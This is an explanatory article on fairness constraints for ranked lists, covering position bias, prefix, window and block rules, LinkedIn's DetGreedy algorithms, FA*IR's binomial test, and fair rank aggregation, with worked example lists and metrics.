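# Group-representation constraints on ranked lists: prefix, window and block rules and what they guarantee

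## Why does it matter where in a list a group appears?

Search engines, job sites, online shops and news feeds present results as ranked lists. A group-representation constraint reserves a minimum share of the places in such a list for members of a chosen group, such as women among job candidates, and sometimes also caps that share. The simplest version counts the group's members in the whole list. Stricter versions also govern where those members appear, because many readers never reach the end.

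Most of these lists are made by scoring every candidate, sorting them from highest score to lowest and returning the first *k*, the "top *k*". The survey *Fairness in Ranking* (Zehlike, Yang and Stoyanovich, 2022) gives the example of a university with eight applicants, four of them women. Each applicant's score is the sum of a school grade and two test results, and the admissions officer interviews the top four. On score alone, those are three men and one woman. If the officer replaces the man in fourth place (10 points) with the woman in fifth (8 points), half the interviews go to women, which matches their share of the applicants. But the officer interviews in list order, and two men still come first. For women to have their half at every point down the list, a woman with 11 points has to move above a man with 12.

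Women are the protected group in this example, meaning the group whose presence in the list someone has decided to secure. The target share, written *p*, is the proportion of places they are meant to have, which here is one half. Both are set outside the ranking algorithm. *FA*IR* (Zehlike, Hajian and colleagues, 2017), which presents an algorithm for building lists under such a rule, traces them to law or to a voluntary commitment. Its examples are a US goal that 12% of workers in federal agencies be people with disabilities, and a Spanish requirement that women make up at least 40% of political candidates in voting districts above a certain size.

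### How far down people read

Sapiezynski, Zeng and colleagues (2019), in *Quantifying the Impact of User Attention on Fair Group Representation*, cite estimates that the first Google result receives about 30% of all clicks and the first page about 90%. The figures are old, and on their own they are weak evidence that position itself attracts clicks, since a good search engine puts the best results first and people would click those anyway. But the pattern largely held even when the results were in reverse order.

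*A Study of Position Bias in Digital Library Recommender Systems* (Collins, Tkaczyk and colleagues, 2018) studied the effect of position by shuffling recommendations in two services for researchers, Sowiport and JabRef. The top place drew 53% more clicks on Sowiport than it would have if position made no difference, and 87% more on JabRef. Click rates were very low, however, with 1.3% at the top place on JabRef against an expected 0.7%. *Designing Recommendation Exposure and Favorite Lists* (2026) found that users of a platform for short-term work were about ten percentage points less likely to mark a recommendation as a favourite at place 16 than at place 1. Nobody randomised the order within those lists, so some of the drop may reflect better recommendations at the top.

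Readers can behave this way without being lazy. In *Bayesian Rational Search Engine User*, Ma (2026) models a user who spends a little effort inspecting each result and knows that the order is informative but imperfect. The user stops once the best result so far stands out enough from what the rest of the page seems likely to offer. Such a user does no worse by reading straight down than by jumping around, and tends to stop partway. Ma also shows that a more informative ranking concentrates reading on the first place, so a better ranking algorithm can mean fewer readers for a group low in the list. Patro, Porcaro and colleagues (2022) add in *Fair ranking* that a small difference in estimated relevance can become a large difference in expected attention.

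Layout also affects where people look. Kang, de Rijke and Oosterhuis (2026), in *Following the Eye-Tracking Evidence*, review studies in which people looking at a single list concentrate on the top left of the page. They also analysed eye-tracking data from 87 people choosing films on streaming-style screens with rows that swipe sideways. Attention fell from the top rows to the bottom ones, as expected, but the usual top-left pattern did not hold along the rows. Assuming that people read from the top down is therefore more reasonable for a single vertical list than for other designs.

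The task also changes how much people look at. Kaya and Bogers (2026), in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, studied recruiters at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, between April 2023 and July 2025. The recruiters viewed 105.7 CVs per job on average, with a median of 84, and clicked on 23.7. Those totals cover every search a recruiter ran for the job, so recruiters may have looked at far fewer CVs in any one list, but the totals are still much larger than the three results someone might glance at in a web search.

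### Three searches on XING

XING is a career network that recruiters use mostly in German-speaking countries. For the FA*IR paper, Zehlike and colleagues collected the first 40 profiles the site returned for each of 54 searches, and used the results of three of those searches.

| Search | Women in the top 10 | Women in the top 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Economist | 10% | 27% |
| Market research analyst | 80% | 57% |
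| Copywriter | 10% | 27% |

They chose these three because the top 10 and the top 40 clearly differed, so the table shows that such differences can happen but can't be used to estimate how often they do.

In the economist search, a recruiter who stopped after ten profiles saw one woman. A recruiter who read all 40 saw eleven, because a third of the people in places 11 to 40 were women. The copywriter search has the same percentages, but the only woman in the first ten was at place 1 for economists and place 7 for copywriters. Someone who read five profiles in each list saw a woman economist but no woman copywriter.

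The economist list can look biased for or against women, depending on how far down a recruiter reads. If the benchmark is women's 27% share of the top 40, their share is above it after three profiles, when the recruiter has seen one woman in three, and below it after four, when the recruiter has seen one in four. By the tenth profile it is down to 10%. Sapiezynski and colleagues found the same effect in simulated audits of a résumé search engine, a dating service and a web search engine, where the verdict on a fixed list could change with the assumption about how much attention each place receives.

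### Five example lists

The five short lists below illustrate the effect. Each has 20 places, split into two pages of ten. The protected group's target share is 30%, which means six places in the list or three on a page. P marks a member of the protected group and a dot marks anyone else.

```
          places 1-10           places 11-20

List A    . . . P . . P . . P   . . . P . . P . . P
List B    . . . . . . . P P P   . . . . . . . P P P
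List C    P P P P P P . . . .   . . . . . . . . . .
List D    . . . . . . P . . .   . P . . . P . . . .
List E    P . . P . . P . . .   P . . P . . P . . .
```

The table shows how many protected items a reader meets in different stretches of each list.

| List | Places the group holds | Places 1–5 | Page 1 | Page 2 | Places 11–17 | Whole list |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4, 7, 10, 14, 17, 20 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 6 |
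| B | 8, 9, 10, 18, 19, 20 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 6 |
| C | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 | 5 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| D | 7, 12, 16 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| E | 1, 4, 7, 11, 14, 17 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 6 |

Only List D misses the target for the whole list, with three protected items instead of six. A rule that counted only the total would treat the other four lists as equal. But the first seven places of List B contain no protected items, and the first six places of List C are all protected items. Lists A and B have the same number of protected items on each page, but List B puts them at the bottom of each page. List E is List A with every protected item moved up three places.

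### Prefixes, windows and blocks

Prefix, window and block rules constrain more than a group's total in the list, and they differ in which stretches of the list they cover. The drawing shows those stretches for a list of eight places, with windows and blocks of four.

```
place      1 2 3 4 5 6 7 8

prefixes   x
           x x
           x x x
           x x x x          (and so on, to all eight)

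windows    x x x x
             x x x x
               x x x x
                 x x x x
                   x x x x

blocks     x x x x
                   x x x x
```

Which kind of constraint suits a list depends on how people read it. A prefix is the first *i* places of a list, for any *i*, and a prefix constraint bounds the group's count in every prefix. A window constraint does the same for every run of *w* consecutive places. A block constraint covers only the separate, equal-length runs that the list is divided into, such as pages. *On the Problem of Underranking in Group-Fair Ranking* (Gorantla, Deshpande and Louis, 2020) defines all three kinds of stretch. The exact minimum for each stretch depends on rounding and on whether the rule allows for chance.

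Some readers start at the top of a list and stop before the end. Alvarez, Mastropietro and Ruggieri (2023), in *The Initial Screening Order Problem*, worked with the human resources department of a large European company, whose officers sometimes searched the whole pool of applicants and sometimes only part of it. The officers looked mainly for people who met the basic requirements, even if someone better was further down. With one place to fill and two suitable applicants, such an officer picks whoever comes first and never evaluates the other. Nobody knows in advance where the reader will stop, so the group needs its share at every possible stopping place, which is what a prefix constraint requires. List B does badly here because the group lacks its share if the reader stops before place 8.

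Some readers look at every result on a page they open. They can't see results on pages they never open, as *Measurement and applications of position bias in a marketplace search engine* (2022) notes of the services marketplace Thumbtack. For these readers, the order within a page matters little, but the number of results from each group on each page matters a great deal. A block constraint therefore suits them, and List B is as good for them as List A.

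Ghosh, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Continuous Fairness On Data Streams*, describe what goes wrong without one. A video or news platform shows 15 recommendations on three pages of five. The 15 are balanced between creators from different ethnic groups, but one group dominates the first pages, and those get most of the attention. A block need not be a page, either. In a hospital example from Ghosh, Du and colleagues (2026), in *CoBLOC*, a demonstration of the same system, the blocks are hourly shifts, and the aim is that no group of patients should keep landing in the later shifts with longer waits. (Both papers use "sliding window" for the most recent items in a stream, which the system then cuts into blocks. That is a different thing from a window constraint.)

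Someone who returns to a feed after a break may begin at place 11 and never see the items above it. This reader finds no protected items in List C and none before place 18 in List B. A window constraint suits this case because it applies wherever reading begins. Gorantla and colleagues point to a related advantage, which is that if the first few items drop out, the remaining list still meets the requirement. This would also help a recruiter whose top candidates have already taken other jobs.

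A window constraint protects only people who read at least as many places as the window is long. Any ten consecutive places in List B hold exactly three protected items, so the list passes a check with a window of ten, even though the seven places from 11 to 17 hold none.

### Presence and merit

All three rules work by counting, so checking one requires each item's place and group but not its quality. The six protected items at the top of List C could be the six best in the list or the six worst, and the count would be the same. Algorithms that enforce the rules do use scores, to choose which members of the group to move up. Counting rules address the first of three things that Gorantla and colleagues say people want from a fair ranking: sufficient presence of each group, consistent treatment of similar individuals, and a portrayal of groups that does not demean them.

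One objection to fixed shares is that groups may differ in how much relevant material they offer. *Evaluating Stochastic Rankings with Expected Exposure* (2020) describes an alternative in which a group's exposure, the attention its positions attract, is proportional to the relevance of its items. Its share then follows from the relevance scores and is not set beforehand.

Much then depends on whether the scores can be trusted. In the FA*IR paper, Zehlike and colleagues give the example of pilots ranked by flight hours. If black pilots have had fewer chances to fly, they have fewer hours, and the ranking carries that disadvantage forward. Zehlike and colleagues also accept that qualifications can differ between groups for legitimate reasons. Their algorithm cannot tell the two cases apart, so the person who sets *p* has to know whether the original ranking rests on improper grounds.

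*Fairness in Information Access Systems* (Ekstrand, Das and colleagues, 2022) describes this disagreement using two older principles, fitness and compensation. Under fitness, goods go to whoever can make the best use of them, which is mostly how search engines work. Under compensation, people who have faced greater burdens are due extra consideration. A fixed minimum share is easiest to defend on grounds of compensation, or by arguing that the scores measure fitness badly.

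Filling a group's quota also does not guarantee that individuals are treated evenly. Alvarez and colleagues simulated a screener who tires and judges less consistently further down the list. That screener could fill the quota for the protected group and still evaluate two similar candidates differently because one came later in the list.

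## What does a prefix constraint require?

*Ranking with Fairness Constraints* (Celis, Straszak and Vishnoi, 2017) gives the most general form of a prefix constraint. For each *k*, whoever sets the rule chooses a lower and an upper bound on each group's count in the first *k* places. The problem is then to find the best list that satisfies all the bounds.

Celis and colleagues define the "best" ranking by giving every item a value at every place and adding up the values. They assume that a better item is worth at least as much as a worse one at the same place, that no item gains value by moving down, and that, for any two items and two places, putting the better item higher never lowers the total. Common measures of ranking quality satisfy these assumptions, including discounted cumulative gain, which adds up the items' scores and gives less weight to those further down the list. If each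 item belongs to one group, swapping two members of the same group doesn't change any group's count. Under these assumptions, putting each group's members in score order also never lowers the total, so the only remaining decision is which group gets each place.

For groups that don't overlap, Celis and colleagues find the best list in polynomial time by turning the task into a minimum-cost flow problem, which means finding the cheapest way to send goods through a network. The running time grows roughly with the number of items times the square of the list's length. If the table has only upper bounds, a much faster greedy method works. It fills the list from the top, choosing for each place the best remaining item whose group is still below its bound.

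With two groups, the greedy method handles minimums too, because "at least three women in the first ten places" means the same as "at most seven men". With three or more groups this trick fails, since a minimum for one group limits all the others jointly. (If items can belong to several groups at once, even finding out whether a permitted list exists can be computationally intractable.)

This general form allows tables that no ranking can satisfy, such as one that requires two members of each of three groups in the first five places.

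### Proportional bounds

In practice people usually calculate the table from target shares. Geyik, Ambler and Kenthapadi (2019), in *Fairness-Aware Ranking in Search & Recommendation Systems*, describe the version LinkedIn built for its recruiter search. Each group's count in the first *k* places must be at least *p* times *k*, rounded down, and at most *p* times *k*, rounded up. (FA*IR starts from a target share too, but sets a lower minimum that allows for chance.) For a group with a 30% target, the first ten rows of the table are:

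```
first k places   1  2  3  4  5  6  7  8  9  10
minimum          0  0  0  1  1  1  2  2  2   3
maximum          1  1  1  2  2  2  3  3  3   3
```

Applied to the five example lists, these bounds give the following results.

| List | Prefixes with too few protected items | Prefixes with too many |
|---|---|---|
| A | none | none |
| B | first 4 to 8, first 14 to 18 | none |
| C | none | first 2 to 16 |
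| D | first 4 to 20 | none |
| E | none | none |

List C passes a one-sided constraint, which sets only a minimum, but fails a two-sided one, which also sets a maximum. Geyik and colleagues consider the minimum more important for fairness, but they include the maximum because giving one group more than its share of places leaves fewer for the others. With only two groups, the maximum adds nothing if both groups have a minimum. List C, for example, has too many protected items at exactly the prefixes where it has too few unprotected items.

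The two bounds together also fix a range of places for each protected item. Item number *i* from the group must fall between places ⌊(*i* − 1)/*p*⌋ + 1 and ⌈*i*/*p*⌉, inclusive, where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down and ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. At 30%, the first protected item must fall in places 1 to 4, the second in 4 to 7, the third in 7 to 10, the fourth in 11 to 14, the fifth in 14 to 17 and the sixth in 17 to 20. Every protected item is at the last place in its range in List A and at the first in List E.

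Researchers who study rank aggregation (combining several rankings into one) call the same requirement "p-fairness", short for proportionate fairness. *Rank Aggregation with Proportionate Fairness* (Wei, Islam and colleagues, 2022) sets each group's target to its share of all the candidates in the ranking, whereas LinkedIn's method accepts any set of target shares.

In their example, the four members of a hiring committee each rank the same 12 applicants, six of them women. Without any constraint, the combined ranking has three women, then six men, then three women. This list satisfies pairwise parity, because the woman ranks higher in exactly half of the pairs of one woman and one man. It fails p-fairness because the first three places are all women, where the maximum is two, and the first nine include three women, where the minimum is four. If the university makes offers from the top down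 until it has filled its posts, such differences determine who gets hired.

### Building a list with DetGreedy

Geyik and colleagues propose four algorithms for turning scores and target shares into a list. LinkedIn chose the simplest, DetGreedy, for its live system. It fills the list from the top, and at each place it follows two steps:

1. If any group would fall below its minimum at this place, take the highest-scoring next candidate from among those groups.
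2. Otherwise, take the highest-scoring next candidate from among the groups that are still below their maximum.

Suppose groups X, Y and Z have target shares of 50%, 30% and 20%. X's candidates score 98, 96, 94, 90 and 85, Y's score 92, 88 and 70, and Z's score 80 and 75. The first six places go as follows.

| Place | Groups short of their minimum | Groups with room below their maximum | Next scores (X, Y, Z) | Choice |
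|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | X, Y, Z | 98, 92, 80 | X, 98 |
| 2 | none | Y, Z | 96, 92, 80 | Y, 92 |
| 3 | none | X, Z | 96, 88, 80 | X, 96 |
| 4 | none | Y, Z | 94, 88, 80 | Y, 88 |
| 5 | Z | not needed | 94, 70, 80 | Z, 80 |
| 6 | X | not needed | 94, 70, 75 | X, 94 |

At place 2 the best remaining candidate is from X, but X may have only one of the first two places, so a candidate from Y takes it. Group Z must have one member in the first five places, so at place 5 its candidate goes in ahead of one who scores 14 points more. Ranking by score alone would have put four members of X, two of Y and none of Z in the first six places.

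DetGreedy considers only the current place, so it can reach a place where it cannot meet every group's minimum. Suppose four groups have shares of 40%, 40%, 10% and 10%, and the best two candidates come from the two small groups. No group has a minimum above zero at place 1 or place 2, and each small group may have one member, so both candidates go in. At place 3, each large group must have one member (40% of three is 1.2, which rounds down to one), but only one of them can take the place, so the other misses its minimum. That group gets place 4, but at place 5 both large groups need a second member, and one of them misses its minimum again.

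Geyik and colleagues prove that DetGreedy never misses a minimum when there are three groups or fewer, and they use a case like the one above to show that it can with four or more. Two groups can need the same place only if both have fallen well behind their exact shares, and their combined shortfall is then always more than one candidate. In the example, each large group is 0.8 of a candidate behind after two places. The remaining groups must together be ahead by the same amount, but the maximum keeps any single group less than one candidate ahead. With three groups, only one group remains, so two groups can't need the same place. With four, two groups can share the lead, as the two small ones do here.

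Two of the other algorithms also take later minimums into account. DetCons follows DetGreedy's first step, but when no minimum is due it picks the group whose next minimum is due soonest. Geyik and colleagues give an example with shares of 55%, 30% and 15%, where the groups have five, three and one members in the first nine places. The first group needs its sixth member by place 11, and the third group needs its second only by place 14, so place 10 goes to the first group regardless of scores. In the four-group case above, DetCons would give places 1 and 2 to the large groups and avoid the collision. DetRelaxed works the same way but rounds these deadlines up to whole places and uses scores to choose among groups whose deadlines tie.

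Neither algorithm missed a minimum in simulations of a million ranking tasks for each number of groups from two to ten. But Geyik and colleagues could prove this only for three groups or fewer.

"Fairness-Aware Ranking in Search & Recommendation Systems with Application to LinkedIn Talent Search" proves that its fourth algorithm, DetConstSort, meets every group's minimum in every prefix, for any number of groups. The algorithm increases the prefix length *k* until some group's minimum rises, then adds that group's next candidate to the end of the list. It moves that candidate up past lower-scoring ones as long as this pushes nobody below the last position their group's minimum allows.

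DetConstSort ignores the maximums, as Wei and colleagues point out. With shares of 40%, 30% and 30%, it can give both of the first two places to the largest group, which should have at most one of them. (The example Wei and colleagues themselves give, with the 12 applicants grouped by seniority, is faulty. Their DetConstSort list breaks a minimum as well, because it has no senior applicant in the first three places and should have one.)

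### Can a list always meet every bound?

A list can always meet the minimums alone if each group has enough candidates. Each minimum is the group's exact share rounded down, so the minimums for the first *k* places never add up to more than *k*. It is less obvious that a list can also stay within every group's maximum at every prefix.

A ranked list can always meet both the lower and upper bounds at every prefix, and the proof comes from work on scheduling. In *Proportionate Progress*, Baruah, Cohen and colleagues (1996) studied how to divide a resource, such as a processor, among tasks that are each entitled to a fixed fraction of its time. They called a schedule "P-fair" if at every moment each task has received its exact entitlement, rounded either down or up. If time slots become places and tasks become groups, a P-fair schedule is such a list.

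The mathematician Robert Tijdeman studied an older version of this question, the chairman assignment problem. A union of states picks a chairman every year and wants each state's total after *k* years to be less than one away from *p* times *k*, where *p* is that state's share. The total is a whole number, so it must be *p* times *k* rounded down or up, which is the same requirement.

To see why a solution exists, first imagine that groups could split a place. Each group takes its target share of every place, so a group with a 30% target gets 0.3 of each. Its first candidate uses 0.3 of each of places 1, 2 and 3 and 0.1 of place 4. Its second uses the remaining 0.2 of place 4, 0.3 of each of places 5 and 6, and 0.2 of place 7. Each candidate therefore fills one whole place in total, spread over the full range the bounds allow, which is places 1 to 4 for the first candidate and 4 to 7 for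 the second. The same holds for every other group, and every place is exactly full.

If such a split arrangement exists, a standard result about matching guarantees that there is also one in which nobody splits a place and every candidate is still in their own range. That arrangement is a list that meets all the bounds.

The argument assumes that no group runs out of candidates. Real searches often return too few people from some group, and Geyik and colleagues suggest choosing from the next-best group when that happens.

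### Finding the closest list, and checking fewer prefixes

Many lists usually meet all the bounds, and a natural choice is the one that changes the original ranking least. The usual measure of change is the Kendall tau distance, the number of pairs of items whose order differs between two lists.

Wei and colleagues prove that, for two groups, a greedy method finds the p-fair list closest to the original. At each position, it places any item that has reached the last place in its range. Otherwise, it places whichever group's next item ranked higher in the original.

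With more groups, a greedy method can put more pairs out of order than necessary. Their example has 20 items in four groups: five in *a*, ten in *b*, four in *c* and one in *d*. In the original order, the first seven items belong to groups *a a b b b d c*. The first four places must contain exactly one *a* and two *b*'s, with one place free. The best choice for the free place is the *d* item, originally 6th, because the first *c* item was 7th. The first five places must contain one *c* and may contain two *a*'s, so the best five items are those originally 1st, 2nd, 3rd, 4th and 7th. The best top four contains the 6th item and the best top five doesn't, so no list can have both. The greedy method keeps the best top four and ends with seven pairs out of order, when five would have been enough.

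Wei and colleagues also give an exact method, but its running time grows exponentially with the number of groups. A faster method finds a list with at most twice as many pairs out of order as the minimum. They left open whether there is a fast exact method that works for any number of groups.

A checkpoint constraint avoids the difficulty by checking only the prefixes of length *b*, 2*b*, 3*b* and so on. *Fair Rank Aggregation* (Chakraborty, Das and colleagues, 2023) defines this as "block fairness", with *b* chosen so that every group's share of *b* places is a whole number. The name is misleading, because each check counts from the top of the list rather than looking at each run of *b* places separately.

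Their algorithm starts with the longest prefix it has to check. It takes each group's best items until every minimum is met, fills the remaining places in the original order as far as the maximums allow, and keeps the chosen items in their original order. It then repeats this for the next shorter prefix, choosing only from the items already selected, and so on up the list. The result is the list closest to the original that meets the constraint, for any number of groups.

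In the 2022 conference version of the paper, Chakraborty and colleagues presented this as an exact method for constraints at every prefix. They later withdrew that claim because they had handled rounding incorrectly, and restricted the result to checkpoints.

The restriction makes the constraint much weaker. For a 30% target the smallest possible *b* is 10, so the example lists are checked only at places 10 and 20. List B passes both checks, although its first seven places contain no protected items. Shares that need a larger *b* allow fewer checks. Shares of 55%, 30% and 15% allow one check every 20 places. If the 12 job applicants are divided into three junior, four mid-career and five senior people, the only check is on the whole list, which any order passes. Checkpoints suit simple shares such as one half, where *b* can be 2.

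*Ranking and Rank Aggregation with Matroid Prefix Constraints* (Ando and Yokoi, 2026) uses matroids to explain why checkpoints make the problem easier and how far the idea extends. A matroid is a collection of permitted sets for which greedy selection, repeatedly taking the best item that still fits, always produces the best permitted set. Bounds on non-overlapping groups at a single prefix form a matroid.

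For several prefixes at once, Ando and Yokoi require the matroids to form a "flag matroid", which guarantees that the best top 10 is part of the best top 20, and so on. The greedy method then gives the closest list. Checkpoint constraints satisfy this condition. The 20-item example above doesn't, because its best top four is not part of its best top five.

The same theory covers rules that simple group counts can't express. Groups may be nested, with minimums for continents and for the countries within them. A rule may also require that the people in the first *k* places could all be assigned to departments with limited numbers of posts. If the matroids don't fit together, greedy methods can miss the closest permitted list even when they always find a permitted one. In Ando and Yokoi's 12-item example, two natural greedy methods each put 21 pairs out of order, but another permitted list puts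 only 20 out of order.

Ando and Yokoi also found a gap in the proof of Chakraborty and colleagues' checkpoint result. The proof improves a list by swapping two items, and a swap that is harmless at one checkpoint can break the bound at an earlier one. The result is correct, and Ando and Yokoi give a different proof of it.

Combining several rankings is harder than repairing one. Even without constraints, finding the list with the fewest total disagreements is NP-hard for three or more rankings, meaning nobody knows an efficient exact method and most computer scientists doubt one exists. Ando and Yokoi show that a group constraint at just one prefix makes the problem NP-hard even for two rankings.

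Researchers therefore look for lists that are provably not much worse than the best. The simplest approach is to repair each ranking separately and keep the repaired list with the fewest total disagreements with the originals. If each repair finds the closest permitted list, the result has at most three times the minimum number of disagreements. In *Improved Rank Aggregation under Fairness Constraint*, Chakraborty, Das and colleagues (2025) lowered this factor to 2.881 for any constraint where the closest permitted list can be found efficiently, which includes checkpoints. For a constraint at a single prefix, they lowered it to just over two.

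*Fairness in Aggregation* (Chakraborty, Mazumdar and colleagues, 2026) measures disagreement between rankings by how many places each item moves. When only the first *k* places matter and the constraint applies only to the group totals across those places, its method finds the best combined list exactly. For a full ranking, the method finds a list whose total disagreement is at most twice the minimum.

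### Measuring how far a list falls short

A constraint either holds or fails, but auditors examining a ranking they did not build usually want to know by how much it fails. Several common measures of this compare prefixes with a target.

The simplest measure is skew at *k*, which Geyik and colleagues define as the natural logarithm of a group's share of the first *k* places divided by its target share. Skew is zero when the shares match, negative when the group has too few places and positive when it has too many. If men should have 40% of the first 100 places but have only 20%, their skew is ln(0.5), or about −0.69. The paper prints −0.3, which is the base-10 logarithm. MinSkew at *k* is the lowest skew of any group. Both measures depend on the choice of *k*, and a group with no members in the first *k* places has a skew of minus infinity unless the auditor adjusts the formula.

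Other measures combine many prefixes into one number. In their survey, Zehlike and colleagues credit Yang and Stoyanovich with the first formal treatment of fairness in rankings to take position into account. One of Yang and Stoyanovich's measures, rKL, compares the group proportions in the first 10 places, the first 20, the first 30 and so on with those in the whole list. Each comparison uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of proportions are identical and grows as they differ. The measure divides the divergence for the first *k* places by log₂ *k*, so that differences near the top count for more, then adds up the results and scales the total.

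Geyik and colleagues adapted this into NDKL, which checks every prefix and compares it with the target shares:

```
NDKL = (1/Z) × sum over i of  KL(shares in first i places, target shares) / log2(i + 1)

Z = sum over i of  1 / log2(i + 1)
```

They also count the prefixes at which at least one group is below its minimum, and call this count the InfeasibleIndex. The measures for the five example lists are as follows.

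| List | Skew at 10, protected group | NDKL | InfeasibleIndex |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.11 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 0.19 | 10 |
| C | 0.69 | 0.65 | 15 |
| D | −1.10 | 0.21 | 17 |
| E | 0 | 0.19 | 0 |

List B, which has no protected items in its first seven places, gets almost the same NDKL score as List E, which meets every bound and starts with a protected item. NDKL measures how far a list departs from the target but not in which direction, as Geyik and colleagues acknowledge. It also gives the most weight to place 1, where any choice is far from 30%. No list can score zero, so an NDKL score means little without a good list's score for comparison.

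Skew at 10 also fails to distinguish List A from List B, as does rKL, whose first cutoff is place 10. Another weakness of rKL is that it compares each prefix with the list's own overall make-up, so List D, with three protected items instead of six, is measured against a share of 15% and gets a fairly good score. Only the InfeasibleIndex separates the two lists that meet the proportional bounds from the three that don't, but it gives a miss at place 18 the same weight as one at place 4.

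## How does FA*IR decide that a list has too few protected candidates?

FA*IR, the 2017 algorithm by Zehlike and colleagues, rejects a list only when the protected group's count in some prefix is so low that chance is an unlikely explanation. Its minimums are lower than the proportional ones because a list can miss those by chance alone. Suppose a lottery fills 20 places and gives each to the protected group with probability 30%, the group's target share. About 60% of the resulting lists have fewer protected items than the proportional minimum in at least one prefix.

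The test compares every prefix with the lottery. If the first *i* places hold *c* protected candidates, it calculates the probability that the lottery would have put *c* or fewer there. The binomial distribution, which describes the number of heads in a series of tosses of a weighted coin, gives the answer:

```
F(c; i, p) = sum over j = 0 to c of  C(i, j) × p^j × (1 − p)^(i − j)
```

Here C(*i*, *j*) is the number of ways to choose *j* places out of *i*. If F is at most α, the prefix fails, and one failing prefix is enough to reject the list. The significance level α is the accepted risk of rejecting a fair prefix, and Zehlike and colleagues set it at 0.1. A higher α makes the rule stricter. The test sets no maximum number of protected items, so List C passes with all six at the top.

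### The table of minimum counts

Once *p* and α are fixed, each prefix length has a minimum number of protected candidates it needs to pass. With a 30% target and α = 0.1, the probability that the lottery puts no protected candidate in the first six places is 0.7⁶, or 11.8%. This is above 10%, so a six-place prefix with none passes. For seven places the probability is 0.7⁷, or 8.2%, so a prefix with none fails. The first protected candidate must therefore appear by place 7. The later minimums are calculated the same way.

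| Protected candidates so far | Longest prefix that passes | Probability of so few | Next prefix, which fails | Probability of so few |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | first 6 | 11.8% | first 7 | 8.2% |
| 1 | first 11 | 11.3% | first 12 | 8.5% |
| 2 | first 15 | 12.7% | first 16 | 9.9% |
| 3 | first 20 | 10.7% | first 21 | 8.6% |

The list needs one protected candidate by place 7, two by place 12 and three by place 16, and three are still enough at place 20. List D has its protected candidates at places 7, 12 and 16, so it is the sparsest 20-place list that passes. It gives the group 15% of the places against a target of 30%, whereas a proportional minimum would require six protected candidates.

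List B, which has six protected items, fails because there are none in its first seven places.

Whether the XING lists pass depends heavily on the target. At 40%, the table requires one protected candidate by place 5 and two by place 9. The copywriter list fails at place 5 because its first woman is at place 7. The economist list fails at place 9 because its only woman so far is at place 1. In the search for market research analysts, men are the scarce group, and the list passes with two in the first ten. At 50%, the table requires three by place 9, so the analyst list fails too. At 30%, the economist list passes. *FAIRSEARCH* (Zehlike, Sühr and colleagues, 2020) uses this example to introduce its software for the test.

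When the target is low, a short list can pass with few or no protected candidates. Under the US federal goal of 12% for workers with disabilities, a list of 18 candidates passes even if none of them is disabled.

### Why testing every prefix needs a correction

Each prefix test rejects at most 10% of the lottery's lists, but a list has to pass all of them. With the table above, 8.2% of the lottery's lists fail at place 7. Another 4.2% pass there but fail at place 12 with only one protected candidate, and 3.4% pass both but fail at place 16 with only two. In total, the test rejects 15.8% of fair 20-place lists, and this share rises with the length of the list.

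FA*IR therefore lowers the threshold for each prefix so that the list as a whole has a 10% chance of rejection. If the tests were independent, Šidák's correction would give the threshold directly, about 0.001 for 100 places. But the prefixes overlap, so a list with enough protected candidates at place 50 usually has enough at place 51 too. A threshold of 0.001 would therefore be far more lenient than necessary.

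Zehlike and colleagues instead calculate the rejection probability as in the 20-place example. At each place where the minimum rises, they update the probability of each count of protected candidates and drop the lists that have already failed. They then adjust the threshold and recalculate until the rejection probability reaches 10%. In simulations of 10,000 lists, the rejection rates closely matched the calculated ones.

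For a 50% target and 100 places, the corrected threshold is 2.07%. The lottery produces 40 or fewer protected candidates with probability 2.8% and 39 or fewer with probability 1.8%, so the minimum is 40. Without the correction, which protects fair lists from false alarms, the minimum would be 44.

The 2017 method could not find a threshold for some short lists with low targets. Its published table has blanks at 40 places for targets up to 40%, and at 100 places for targets of 10% and 20%. Minimum counts are whole numbers, so the probability of rejecting a fair list changes in jumps and may never equal 10%. For 20 places and a 30% target, requiring the first, second and third protected candidates by places 8, 14 and 18 rejects 10.4% of fair lists. The next more lenient requirement moves the third to place 19 and rejects 9.7%, and no threshold gives a rate between the two.

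Zehlike, Sühr and Castillo (2020), in *A Note on the Significance Adjustment for FA\*IR with Two Protected Groups*, fix this by searching through tables instead of thresholds. Lowering the threshold never raises the minimums, so the possible tables form a single sequence from strictest to most lenient. A list of *k* places has at most about *k*²/2 possible tables. The search narrows the sequence to neighbouring tables and keeps the one whose rejection probability is closest to α. That probability can be slightly above or below 10%.

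In the 20-place case, the closest table has minimums at places 8, 14 and 19. It still requires three protected candidates, but later in the list. List B now passes because its first protected item is at place 8. The other four example lists also pass, so the corrected test doesn't distinguish any of the five from the result of a fair lottery.

### Building a list with two queues

FA*IR also builds lists that pass its test, in the same way as LinkedIn's DetGreedy but without the maximums. It puts the protected candidates in one queue and everyone else in another, both in score order. At each place it takes the higher-scoring of the two front candidates, unless the minimum requires a protected one.

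Suppose the protected candidates score 82, 77, 70 and 65, and the others score 95, 93, 90, 88, 85, 84, 80 and 78. With a 50% target and the uncorrected threshold of 0.1, the list needs at least one protected candidate by place 4, two by place 7 and three by place 9.

| Place | Minimum | Protected so far | Next scores (protected, others) | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 82, 95 | 95 |
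| 2 | 0 | 0 | 82, 93 | 93 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 82, 90 | 90 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 82, 88 | 82, to meet the minimum |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 77, 88 | 88 |
| 6 | 1 | 1 | 77, 85 | 85 |
| 7 | 2 | 1 | 77, 84 | 77, to meet the minimum |
| 8 | 2 | 2 | 70, 84 | 84 |
| 9 | 3 | 2 | 70, 80 | 70, to meet the minimum |
| 10 | 3 | 3 | 65, 80 | 80 |

Ranking by score alone would have put two protected candidates in the top ten, at places 7 and 10. FA*IR includes a third, who scored 70, and leaves out someone who scored 78.

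Zehlike and colleagues measure these losses for each candidate. A candidate suffers a loss if someone with a lower score ranks above them, and the loss is the gap between their score and the lowest score above them. The selection loss is the largest loss among the people left out of the list, here 8 points (78 against 70). The ordering loss is the largest among the people in the list, here 10 points (80 against 70).

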